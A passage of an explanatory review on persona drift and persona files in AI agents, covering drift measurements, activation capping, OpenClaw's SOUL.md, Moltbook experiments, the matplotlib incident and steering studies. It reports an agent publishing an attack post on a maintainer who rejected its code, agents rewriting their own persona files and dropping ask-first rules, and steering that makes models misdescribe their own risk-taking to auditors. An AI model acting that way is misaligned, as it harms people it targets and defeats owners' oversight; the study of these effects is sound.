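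Each model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and pattern of turns as the real session. Drift was the score after filler minus the score after the real session. A long prompt may well change a model's answers whatever it contains, and this comparison removes that effect.

To compare 23 models, Ding and colleagues used one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They tested 22 of the models at 12 points and the other at a single point. In 17 of the 23, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after filler. The differences between models were large, and neither the company nor the presence of a reasoning mode predicted them:

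| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Of the last two models, only Llama kept an assistant-like manner, though both look equally stable. Opus 4.1 had already lost most of that manner after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Ding and colleagues call the Opus result the most pressing open question, and its low starting score probably explains part of it.

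Averaged over six models that drifted, scores fell by 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user and by 0.42 on questions about preferences, but by only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?" So the models still said what they were, but mostly stopped hedging about tastes and opinions. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. OpenClaw's starter persona file, for example, calls for opinions, so someone who uses it might welcome the change.

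The drift appeared early, almost at once in some models and after tens of steps in others, and the gap didn't grow steadily after that. In the main runs, the models received a fixed window of recent text, which could have hidden a gradual build-up, but runs with the full history showed the same pattern. Compaction made hardly any difference, with the gap changing by an average of −0.03 points across all 169 compactions.

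The size of the drift in a typical session is less certain. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165. Judges from five model families disagreed about the direction of the change, and their pooled estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. There is better evidence that something changes. In the session used for the 23 models, a simple program that counted hedges, expressions of preference and similar features detected the same shift without any judge. All five judges also agreed that Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-32B drifted in all 57 sessions. In a September 2026 extension, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Fable 5.1 drifted by an amount between the two.

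The content of a particular session doesn't seem to matter much. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect, while text without content had none. Who wrote the session may matter more. Claude Code sessions produced about twice as much drift as Codex sessions in the same model. All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had produced, so most of them were in effect continuing another model's work. The researchers didn't test how far each model drifts in a session it wrote itself.

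### Why the reminder result is hard to read

Ding and colleagues then inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens before the question, reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and giving an example of a correctly formatted command. Scores rose to near the top of the scale in almost every model.

The reminder nearly gives the model the right answer, since a model that has just read "You don't have aesthetic preferences" will probably not name the kind of code it finds most beautiful. The reminder also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted, so its effect wasn't specific to drift. On new formatting tasks, it increased the share of correct outputs by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of a persona did as well. Repeating the instruction text brought the personality scores to the same high level. A short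 interruption with clear instructions may be enough to make a model more careful for a while, whether or not it mentions the model's character.

Whether the drift hurt performance depended on the task. When the prompt asked for a single command with no introduction, the Anthropic models often broke the format after a real session, and several others kept the format but wrote far more than they did after filler text. When the models continued the coding work, the real session made their next tool call more accurate. Ding and colleagues attributed this to useful information in the history, such as file names and error messages, because the benefit nearly vanished when the next task was different.

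### A direction for the default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged each model's activations as it answered a set of questions, both as itself and when prompted to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the role average from the default average to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default. The direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to claim a human name or a life story.

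They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each kind of subject. In coding and writing, the models moved slightly from the default but stayed within their normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, the models moved much further. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

"Drift" may be a misleading word for some of this movement. The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the content of the user's latest message, which accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. A philosophical conversation can therefore look like a steady slide because the user's questions become more probing, and a practical request might bring the model straight back.

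To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. At each step, a program replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Take v to have length 1 and τ to be 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2v and the position becomes 5.

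With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent when prompts told the model to adopt a harmful persona, and it did not lower performance on four tests of general ability. The evidence that capping limits gradual drift in long conversations is only a handful of case studies. In one of them, Llama began to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version did not. Capping also works against any assigned character that is far from the model's default, so it does not help when a persona file loses its influence.

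### Why coding looks safe in one study and not in the other

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models close to their default, while Ding and colleagues found drift after coding. These results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues stopped the coding and asked about tastes and feelings. Such questions are closer to the kind of message that moves models along the Assistant Axis. A coding session may leave the way a model behaves while coding unchanged and still change how it answers the next personal question.

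Both studies tested Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which helps rule out a simple difference between models as the reason the results differ. Qwen stayed within the assistant range in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but its answers to personal questions shifted in all 57 of Ding and colleagues' sessions. Llama was stable on both measures. Session length is a less likely explanation, because drift appeared so early in the coding sessions.

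It is still unclear whether the two measures detect the same thing inside the model, so a low reading on one doesn't guarantee a low reading on the other. Ding and colleagues steered a model along one internal direction but couldn't reproduce the change in its answers.

### Where models end up when they talk to each other

In both studies, a person or a simulated user kept supplying new material. When two models talk only to each other, each model's replies become the other's input, and small habits can build up. Researchers call the pattern these conversations settle into an "attractor state", a term borrowed from physics.

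The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" pattern in Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols (cited in Ko and Geiping, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026). *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in models from four companies (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), which reached the spiritual or symbolic stage by the midpoint of a dialogue and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that assigned the stages.

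Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked the embeddings of their replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings started in a region common to the different models and moved toward an end region that differed by model. The end points were similar when the researchers repeated selected debates, and the models still separated when the researchers removed the opposing roles. When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners shifted toward its style, including its tendency to comment on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

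One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. To show that the end regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and take any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two sets equals

(distance between their centres)² + spread of the first + spread of the second.

The ratio is therefore above 1 for any two models with some spread, even if they end up in the same region. With equal spreads, complete overlap gives a ratio of 2, and five of the eight models score below 2 or barely above it. The repeated debates are better evidence for the attractors.

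The unequal pull is the most relevant finding for someone who writes persona files. An agent that negotiates with another company's agent may pick up some of the other agent's manner, and how much depends partly on which two models are involved. However, the debates gave the agents positions to defend rather than personalities, so they don't show whether an agent with a stronger persona would resist the pull.

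### The time course, and the test that is missing

The two kinds of drift seem to follow different courses. Assigned personas fade quickly at first and then keep fading. In Leins and colleagues' conversations without reminders, ratings fell by about 20 points in total, roughly 8 of them between the first and second ratings and about 2.4 at each later rating. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, fidelity kept declining over a hundred rounds. In coding sessions, the shift away from the default came early and then stayed level or shrank slightly. These results come from different models, characters and measures, so the comparison is a rough guide at best.

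None of these experiments followed a numeric setting for anything like that long:

| Study | How the prompt set the character | Longest interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Trait scores | 10 turns |
| Cho and Cheong | Trait scores | 20 turns |
| *Stable Personas* | Words, or ratings on a 7-point scale | 18 turns |
| Leins and colleagues | Words | 28 turns |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Named fictional characters | More than 100 rounds |
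| Ding and colleagues | No assigned character | 2,484 user turns |

*Stable Personas* comes closest to testing numeric personality settings in long conversations. It gave models the same ADHD characters in words and in numbers. Over 18 turns, observers' ratings of the high-symptom characters fell by 4.0 points with words and 2.7 with numbers. For moderate symptoms, the ratings fell by 2.7 and 1.3. The moderate result may only mean that the ratings had less room to fall with numbers, which had produced weaker symptoms than words in single responses (13.4 against 17.6). That doesn't explain the high-symptom result, because there the numbers had produced slightly stronger symptoms. So characters set with numbers may drift a little less than those set with words, at least over a short conversation. But the ratings measured symptoms, not Big Five traits, and an agent that works all day would run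 for far more than 18 turns.

A developer who needs to know whether the dial still works in a longer job can run a small version of the test. The developer runs the same long session with the dial at 20, at 80 and absent, copies each session at several points, and gives the agent in each copy a choice that the trait should affect, such as whether to grant a late return. If the agents at 20 and 80 grow more alike as the session goes on, the dial is losing its effect. If all three agents shift together while the gap between 20 and 80 stays the same, the session has changed the agent's general behaviour and the dial still works.

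## Persona files in deployed agents

In the experiments above, researchers controlled nearly everything the model read. In everyday use, a persona file shares the prompt with operating rules, notes from earlier days and instructions fetched from websites. The owner can rewrite the file, and often the agent can too. This makes evidence from deployed agents harder to interpret, but it shows how persona files work under real conditions.

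### How SOUL.md reaches the model

OpenClaw runs in the background on its owner's computer and keeps the agent's settings in a folder of plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* and OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a page of the project's documentation, describe how those files become a prompt:

1. Something starts a turn. It can be a message, a scheduled job or a "heartbeat", a check-in about every 30 minutes.
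2. OpenClaw writes the first part of the system prompt, which covers the agent's tools, a short safety reminder and similar matters.
3. It adds the files from the folder. SOUL.md contains the persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md contains the operating rules. Other files hold the agent's name, facts about the user, notes on tools and long-term memory.
4. It sends all this to the model together with the conversation so far.

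The text of SOUL.md is already in the prompt when the model starts, so the model doesn't need to open the file. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a different file, AGENTS.md, as the primary one governing how the agent behaves. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises owners to put operating rules in AGENTS.md and keep SOUL.md for "voice, stance, and style".

OpenClaw cuts files that are too long and leaves a marker where it cut. In the July 2026 documentation, the default limits are 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 for all files together. Two months earlier, the documented limit per file was 12,000, so a long file could lose its ending under the old limit but not the new one. The starter SOUL.md is unlikely to be cut because it has fewer than 2,000 characters. The risk is greater for a memory file that grows every day.

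An OpenClaw agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with a shorter prompt. Sub-agents receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, so they don't get the persona. If the invented shop's agent passed a refund decision to a sub-agent, the sub-agent would decide without the persona in its prompt.

Compaction is less of a threat because it leaves the persona file in the system prompt untouched. It summarises only the older messages of a conversation, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*. The summary may still drop earlier replies that showed how the persona talks. Compaction hardly affected drift in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, though those models had no assigned persona.

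A model may not follow a persona file even when the file is loaded into its prompt. OpenClaw describes the safety reminders in its system prompt as advisory, and it recommends tool permissions, approval steps and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) for limits that must be enforced. The "Boundaries" section of a persona file is also advisory, because it is text in the same prompt.

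### Thirteen agents on a social network

Moltbook is a site like Reddit, launched in January 2026, where AI agents post and comment and people are only supposed to watch. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents there for a week. A scheduler started a session for each agent about every 20 minutes, for a total of roughly 400 per agent.

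The control agent had the default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a different SOUL.md, four had a different model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md. The researchers measured the length of posts and comments, the number of forums each agent used, and how often certain kinds of wording appeared. The table shows the control and the four agents with different SOUL.md files.

| Agent | From its SOUL.md | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Contradictions per 100 sentences | Forums |
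|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" | 9 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | "every question deserves a complete answer" | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | "Every popular opinion has a blind spot" | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | "You use people's own words back at them" | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Control | "Concise when needed, thorough when it matters" | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

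Average length ran from 9 to 261 words across the persona files, from 96 to 216 across the four alternative models, and from 66 to 93 across the rule files. Much of the persona range comes from one agent, Oracle. Without it, the longest average among the persona agents is about three times the shortest, compared with a little over twice for the models. Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant lever in their abstract, though they later write that no layer dominates everywhere.

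The files plainly changed how the agents wrote, even on a live site full of other agents' posts. But several of the results match explicit instructions in the files. For example, Oracle's file also contains the rule "Never ask questions", and Oracle asked none. Such results are good evidence that a model follows simple instructions about style, but much weaker evidence that a personality produced the style.

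Wilson and colleagues rated each persona high, medium or low on the Big Five traits themselves, without giving the agents a questionnaire. They rated both Oracle and Contrarian low in agreeableness. If that trait were driving the agents' behaviour, both should contradict others often, but Contrarian did so at the highest rate of all thirteen agents and Oracle at the lowest. This difference is predictable from the wording of the persona files but not from the trait label. The labels also conflict for Mirror, which is high in extraversion in its Big Five profile but introverted in its Myers-Briggs one.

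The contradiction measure is also broad. It counts "But", "However" and "Actually" as well as phrases such as "I disagree", so a comment that praises a post and then adds a "but" scores as a contradiction. Contrarian very likely did argue more than the others, but it is unclear how much of its 32.7 is real disagreement.

### One agent for each file

Each condition had only one agent. Hundreds of sessions give a good estimate of how that agent wrote, but not of how a second agent with the same file would have written. Most of the agents kept memories and a continuing session, so an early habit could affect everything that followed. Chance could easily explain a difference as small as 84 versus 92 words, but not one as large as 9 versus 261.

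Nine of the thirteen agents had identical default SOUL.md files, but the average length of what they wrote ranged from 66 to 216 words, and their contradiction rates ranged from 4.8 to 20.2. So a persona file that doesn't specify length gives a developer little idea of how much the agent will write.

The scheduler gave the groups different instructions, which further complicates the comparison. Each time it woke the agents, it instructed the control and the persona agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the agents with other models only to engage with the platform, and the agents with extra rules to follow AGENTS.md. All four rule agents had lower contradiction rates than the control. The researchers attribute this to the rules, but the different wake-up message could also explain it.

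The message sent to the persona agents about every 20 minutes is also a reminder, like those that slowed fading in Leins and colleagues' experiment. The study therefore can't show how well a persona file holds up without reminders. It also doesn't show how well the file held up with them, because the paper averages its results over the whole week and reports no trend.

Results for the rule files are a warning against assuming that agents do whatever a file asks. Two agents, Sentinel and Ghost, had the same cautious rules, including "Prefer short, measured responses over lengthy ones". They averaged 85 and 93 words. The two agents with permission to act freely, and no request for brevity, averaged 66 and 89. The cautious rules also discouraged joining new forums without careful thought, yet Ghost was active in eleven, more than any other agent, and Sentinel in four. (Commenting in a forum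 is not quite the same as joining it.)

Ghost had no memory between sessions and Sentinel did. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory can't grow attached to a few familiar forums. With only one agent of each kind, chance explains the difference equally well. Only Oracle was brief, possibly because its whole file describes someone who says little, whereas the brevity rule was one line near the end of a long list. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

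### Choices the study did not measure

The instruction in Oracle's persona file to make one post or comment per long session would have made a better test. The heartbeat file, which all thirteen agents shared, included an instruction to find three interesting posts in every session and comment. These instructions conflicted, so the number of comments would have shown which one Oracle followed. The paper reports how long Oracle's comments were but not how many it made.

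Other lines in the files concern values more than style. Contrarian's file tells it to say so clearly when someone changes its mind, Mirror's tells it never to be sycophantic, and the default file tells agents to keep private things private. To test these instructions, a researcher could give Contrarian a decisive argument, confidently tell Mirror something false, or have a stranger ask an agent for its owner's address. Wilson and colleagues did none of this, so their results don't show whether a persona file that changes an agent's writing also changes its decisions.

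### What public posts can show

Researchers can also study the many agents on Moltbook that other people configured. Wilson and colleagues cite *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) as an example of this approach. They credit it with the strong claim that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its SOUL.md and hardly on social feedback, so that the agent is little affected by its surroundings but reacts sharply to edits of the file. The paper's subtitle, "Separating human influence from emergent behavior in AI agent societies", indicates a different question, which is how much of what agents post comes from people.

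Researchers can't tell from posts alone whether an agent follows its persona file. They would also need to read the file, which sits on the owner's private machine and is not accessible from Moltbook, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out. An account that keeps the same tone for weeks may be following a detailed SOUL.md, showing the model's default persona, or posting what its owner tells it to write.

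Moltbook also gives agents its own instructions. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), an agent that joins adds a line to its heartbeat file, then fetches a list of steps from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries them out. The site instructs agents to "be the friend who shows up". Thousands of agents could therefore be sociable mainly because of one file on Moltbook's server, rather than because of the personas their owners wrote.

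People may account for much of the activity on Moltbook. Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as agents produced 54 per cent of it. He adds that it is unclear whether these people were prompting their agents or doing something more manual. Either way, a consistent style on Moltbook is poor evidence about persona files unless the researcher also knows what the file contained and whether a person was prompting the agent or writing the posts.

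### Agents that edit their own file

By default, an OpenClaw agent can change its own SOUL.md, and the starter file includes an invitation to do so. The file also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the agent could fail to follow it.

Such an edit carries over into new sessions, unlike persona drift in a long conversation, which leaves the persona file unchanged so that a fresh session restores the original description. Each edit builds on the last, and over weeks a series of small changes could add up to a character nobody chose. The documentation doesn't make clear whether an edit takes effect at once. According to one OpenClaw page, the files go into the prompt on the first turn of a session, but according to the page from May 2026, they go in on every turn.

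Owners can also ask the agent to rewrite its persona file. OpenClaw's personality guide offers a prompt to paste in, which tells the agent to give itself strong opinions, permission to swear and a rule to be brief, and to delete every rule that "sounds corporate". The agent decides which rules those are, so it might well delete one about asking permission.

Agents can be prevented from editing their own persona files by an instruction or by file permissions. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) put a sentence at the bottom of its agents' SOUL.md telling them not to modify the file. The same file still contains OpenClaw's usual advice about the agent's files, "Read them. Update them.", so an agent has to work out that the ban overrides the advice. Wilson and colleagues withheld write permission, which doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction. Neither experiment measured what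 happens when agents are free to edit, which Wilson and colleagues list as future work.

### The matplotlib incident

The best-known case of a persona file going wrong is from February 2026. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, describes it first-hand in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An account run by an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had written the issue to help new programmers get started, and the project required the involvement of a human who understood the change. He closed the request.

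The agent replied with a link to a roughly 1,100-word post on its own website. In the post, it named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent later published an apology.

Days afterwards, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and shared its SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reprinted in a later post on The Shamblog. The file opened with "Your a scientific programming God!" It included instructions not to stand down when right, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", to choose charm over cruelty, and not to be an asshole. It also included praise for free speech.

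Shambaugh thinks the persona file primed the agent for drama, but the agent's post broke as many lines of the file as it followed. For example, the file told the agent to be brief and charming, and the post was an 1,100-word attack. The file's instructions were so mixed that almost any conduct would match one of them. Testing whether the combative lines mattered would require giving the same model the same rejection many times, with and without those lines. Nobody has reported doing this, and it would be hard to do now because the operator had switched between several models and didn't name them.

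The operator's other instructions may have mattered as much as the file. The operator says they told the agent to blog often about its work and answered its questions about comments with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent already had a website and a habit of posting, and these instructions gave it no reason to check first. The default persona files from April and July 2026 tell agents to ask before acting externally when in doubt, but Rathbun's file has no such line. If the February default had one, either a person or the agent removed it.

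It is also unclear who wrote the rest of the file. The spelling mistakes suggest a person, while other lines read like a model's work, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech appeared. For the case where the agent acted alone, Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote a combative file or the agent made it combative through its own edits. He suspects a mixture of both.

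Another possible source for much of the text is the ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's guide. Rathbun's file and the prompt share lines on brevity, swearing, humour and "charm over cruelty", some of them nearly word for word. If the prompt was already public in February, the operator could have pasted it in and let the agent rewrite the file. That would explain the passages in a model's style without any gradual change of character, and the prompt's order to delete corporate-sounding rules could explain why the line about asking first is missing. The "God" line and "Don't stand down" aren't in the prompt, so it wouldn't explain them.

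It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Activity records show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but an operator could have sent it an order at any point. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media calls Rathbun an "alleged" agent, and the AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) also treats the story as an allegation. Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift from self-editing, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

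Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked to see the history of the agent's SOUL.md, but the operator shared only one version. A dated copy of every change, stored where the agent couldn't alter it, would have shown when each line appeared and whether the file changed before the attack.

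## Experiments inside the model: why self-description and action separate

In the matplotlib case, nobody could tell which part of the prompt, if any, had made the agent combative. Researchers who have a model's weights can avoid this problem by leaving the prompt alone and changing the model's internal activations. Several groups have studied personality this way. One asked why a persona changes a model's questionnaire answers much more easily than its choices, and found that the gap remained when the same internal change was present in both tests. Another found internal features that did shift choices, but it studied different traits and defined behaviour more loosely.

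### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its activations at one or more layers (the successive stages of its computation). One common form is

h′ = h + α × σ × v,

where h is the activations at one layer, v is a direction of length 1, σ is how much the activations normally vary along it (their standard deviation) and α is the dose. If σ is 3, a dose of 1 adds 3v and a dose of −1 subtracts 3v.

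To find a direction for boldness, researchers can take the model's average activations for descriptions of bold people and subtract the average for descriptions of cautious people, much as Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis. Adding this direction to the model's activations should make the model bolder, and subtracting it should make the model more cautious.

When a persona is given in the prompt, the model may connect it more readily with the personality statements in one test than with the card game in the other. Steering helps with this problem because researchers can add the same direction to the same layers in both tests. If that direction represents a general willingness to take risks, the model should both describe itself as bolder and act more boldly.

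### Nine directions for risk-taking

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four models with freely available weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B). The behavioural tasks were the Columbia Card Task, which Han and colleagues had also used, and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the balloon task, the model decides in advance how many times to pump a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point.

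They also used two questionnaires. One was a 44-item Big Five test, scored for the profile typical of human risk-takers: high openness and extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the other, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horses. The researchers read the probability of each possible answer instead of having the models write answers out, and calculated, for example, the odds that a model would turn over more than half the cards.

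The nine ways of building a direction fall into four groups. For comparison, the researchers also steered each model in eight random directions. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of a random direction. The table gives the median effects, measured in the same standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Methods | What the bold side looked like | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
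|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 3 | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 2 | "extremely outgoing, energetic, sociable, and assertive" | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 2 | No text, only rounds in which the model would choose a high number | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 2 | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |

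Both kinds of trait description changed what the models said about themselves but not what they did. These directions had a clear effect on self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but had no clear effect in any of the 40 cases on the behavioural tasks. One set of descriptions included a person who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards", but it didn't reliably make models turn over more cards.

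By contrast, directions from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 cases but had little effect on self-report. Task instructions had clear effects on both, in 11 of 16 behavioural cases and 24 of 32 self-report cases.

Raising the dose didn't close the gap between self-description and action. Kocielnik and colleagues tried doses from 0.5 to 8, and the average behavioural effect of the trait descriptions always stayed within the range of the random directions. Individual models did change their behaviour at high doses, but not reliably in the intended direction. Some became bolder, nearly always in the balloon task, while Qwen became more cautious in the card task when the researchers pushed it toward boldness.

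### What the behavioural directions contain

The task-instruction direction appears to be the only one that affects both self-report and behaviour, but it may reflect quantity as well as risk, because "flip as many cards as possible" calls for both a large number and risk-taking. To separate the two, the researchers built twelve directions for surface features, such as quantity words, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items. They then removed from each steering direction whatever it shared with these twelve. For example, if v is 0.6q + 0.8r, where q is a quantity direction and r is at right angles to it, only 0.8r remains.

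After this removal, the task instructions kept 32 per cent of their behavioural effect, or only 14 per cent with a different averaging method. At every dose, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from the effects of random directions. A direction built from "Always turn over many cards", which doesn't mention risk, had a larger effect on the card task than one built from the instruction to take maximum risks.

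In both tasks, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so removing quantity in this test may also remove part of boldness in these games. A task where the riskier option was the smaller number would better separate boldness from quantity.

The directions from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their behavioural effect after the same removal, so quantity words explain less of that effect. But these directions don't seem to represent a general taste for risk either. Directions built from card choices hardly affected the balloon task, and vice versa. On average, they kept 7 per cent of their effect when moved to the other task.

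The way the researchers built the directions suggests one reason. They compared rounds of the card game where the model would turn over many cards with rounds where it would turn over few. Those rounds also differ in the number of losing cards and the size of the gains and losses, so a direction built this way may partly represent how favourable a round looks. Steering would then make the model misjudge the odds rather than make it more willing to gamble.

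### The same words as a prompt

Kocielnik and colleagues also put the trait descriptions and task instructions into an ordinary system prompt, using exactly the text from which they had built the directions. (The model's own choices have no text, so they left those out.) For each method, they calculated

behavioural share = b / (|b| + |s|),

where b is the change in behaviour and s is the change in self-report. A method that changed only behaviour would score 1, and one that changed only self-report would score 0.

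The methods ranked in a similar order under prompting and steering, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Task instructions had a median share of 0.51 as prompts and 0.12 as steering directions, while trait descriptions had 0.15 and 0.04. The imbalance therefore occurs with prompts too, although prompts were somewhat better at changing behaviour. The shares are useful for comparing methods, but a share of 0.5 doesn't mean that behaviour and self-report changed equally in practical terms, because a questionnaire and a card game have different scales.

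An effect can also be real when the share is low. At the standard dose, prompts changed the models' answers about eleven times as much as steering did. The prompt describing a thrill-seeker affected behaviour roughly a hundred times as much as the steering direction did. No prompt moved behaviour the wrong way on average in any model. The 0 out of 40 result therefore applies to weak steering and doesn't mean that a bold persona in a prompt leaves choices unchanged. In the foraging experiment by Okada and colleagues, a few sentences about risk likewise changed choices a great deal.

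### Saying one thing and doing another

If one direction mainly affects self-report and another mainly affects behaviour, combining them should control both. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed the two in different proportions. When both directions pointed toward boldness, or both toward caution, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91 per cent of cases.

They then reversed the self-report part. Self-description and behaviour now moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. The reversal worked least well on Ministral. These rates count only the direction of each change, not its size, and a larger share of the self-report direction weakened the behavioural effect. But the result is a problem for anyone auditing an agent with a questionnaire, because someone with access to the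 weights could change the answers without making the agent any safer.

### Features that did change choices

Zhang, Wang and Su got a more encouraging result in *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder with one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can add to the activations.

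To find features for the Big Five, the researchers compared 500 pairs of texts for each trait, with each pair showing opposite reactions to the same situation. In one pair for neuroticism, a person stuck in traffic before a meeting feels hopeless in one text, and stays positive and looks for solutions in the other. Since both texts start with the same situation, a feature active for only one of them is less likely to be about traffic or meetings.

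Many features that passed this test had no useful effect when added to the model, so the researchers screened them. They steered the model with each feature at several strengths, asked how it would behave in certain situations and looked for answers that changed in line with the trait. A language model made the initial selection, and psychologists checked its choices. In a test on 723 candidates, the language model accepted 286, and the psychologists agreed with only 103 of those.

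They then tried one feature per trait on TRAIT, the set of realistic situations from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* In each situation, a user asks for advice and the model explains its reasoning before choosing an option. The table shows how often it chose an option typical of someone high in the trait. The last column gives the results of persona prompts for the low and high ends of the trait.

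| Trait | Feature lowered | No steering | Feature raised | Persona prompt, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% | 61% and 76% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% | 82% and 86% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% | 21% and 57% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% | 13% and 22% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% | 40% and 62% |

All five traits moved in the intended direction, though openness hardly moved. Steering changed neuroticism much more than the prompt did, while the prompt had the wider range for extraversion and openness. At least 94 per cent of the steered answers were still coherent and followed the instructions. Steering with a cruder neuroticism direction, built from average differences in activations, left only 14 to 28 per cent of answers usable, and in one failure the model kept repeating that it felt stuck.

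Adjusting the same features also changed accuracy on SocialEval, a test of social abilities. Lowering conscientiousness reduced the teamwork score from 61 to 43 per cent, while raising it increased the score to 63 per cent. Raising agreeableness reduced accuracy on managing details from 50 to 37 per cent and on creative skill from 63 to 47 per cent. These side effects matter to a developer who only wanted a kinder agent, though Zhang and colleagues regard them as evidence that the features work like human traits, which also have benefits and drawbacks.

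Some of these figures are doubtful. Accuracy on artistic skill rose from 46 to 77 per cent as extraversion went from low to high, but the percentages are consistent with a 13-question test, on which the rise would be four more correct answers. For four abilities, including impulse regulation, the extraversion scores exactly match the neuroticism scores at both the low and high settings. That is very unlikely to happen by chance with two different features, so it may be a copying error, and those rows aren't reliable evidence for either trait.

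### Why the two studies differ

The results look contradictory, but the studies tested different things:

| | Kocielnik and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Risk-taking | Big Five |
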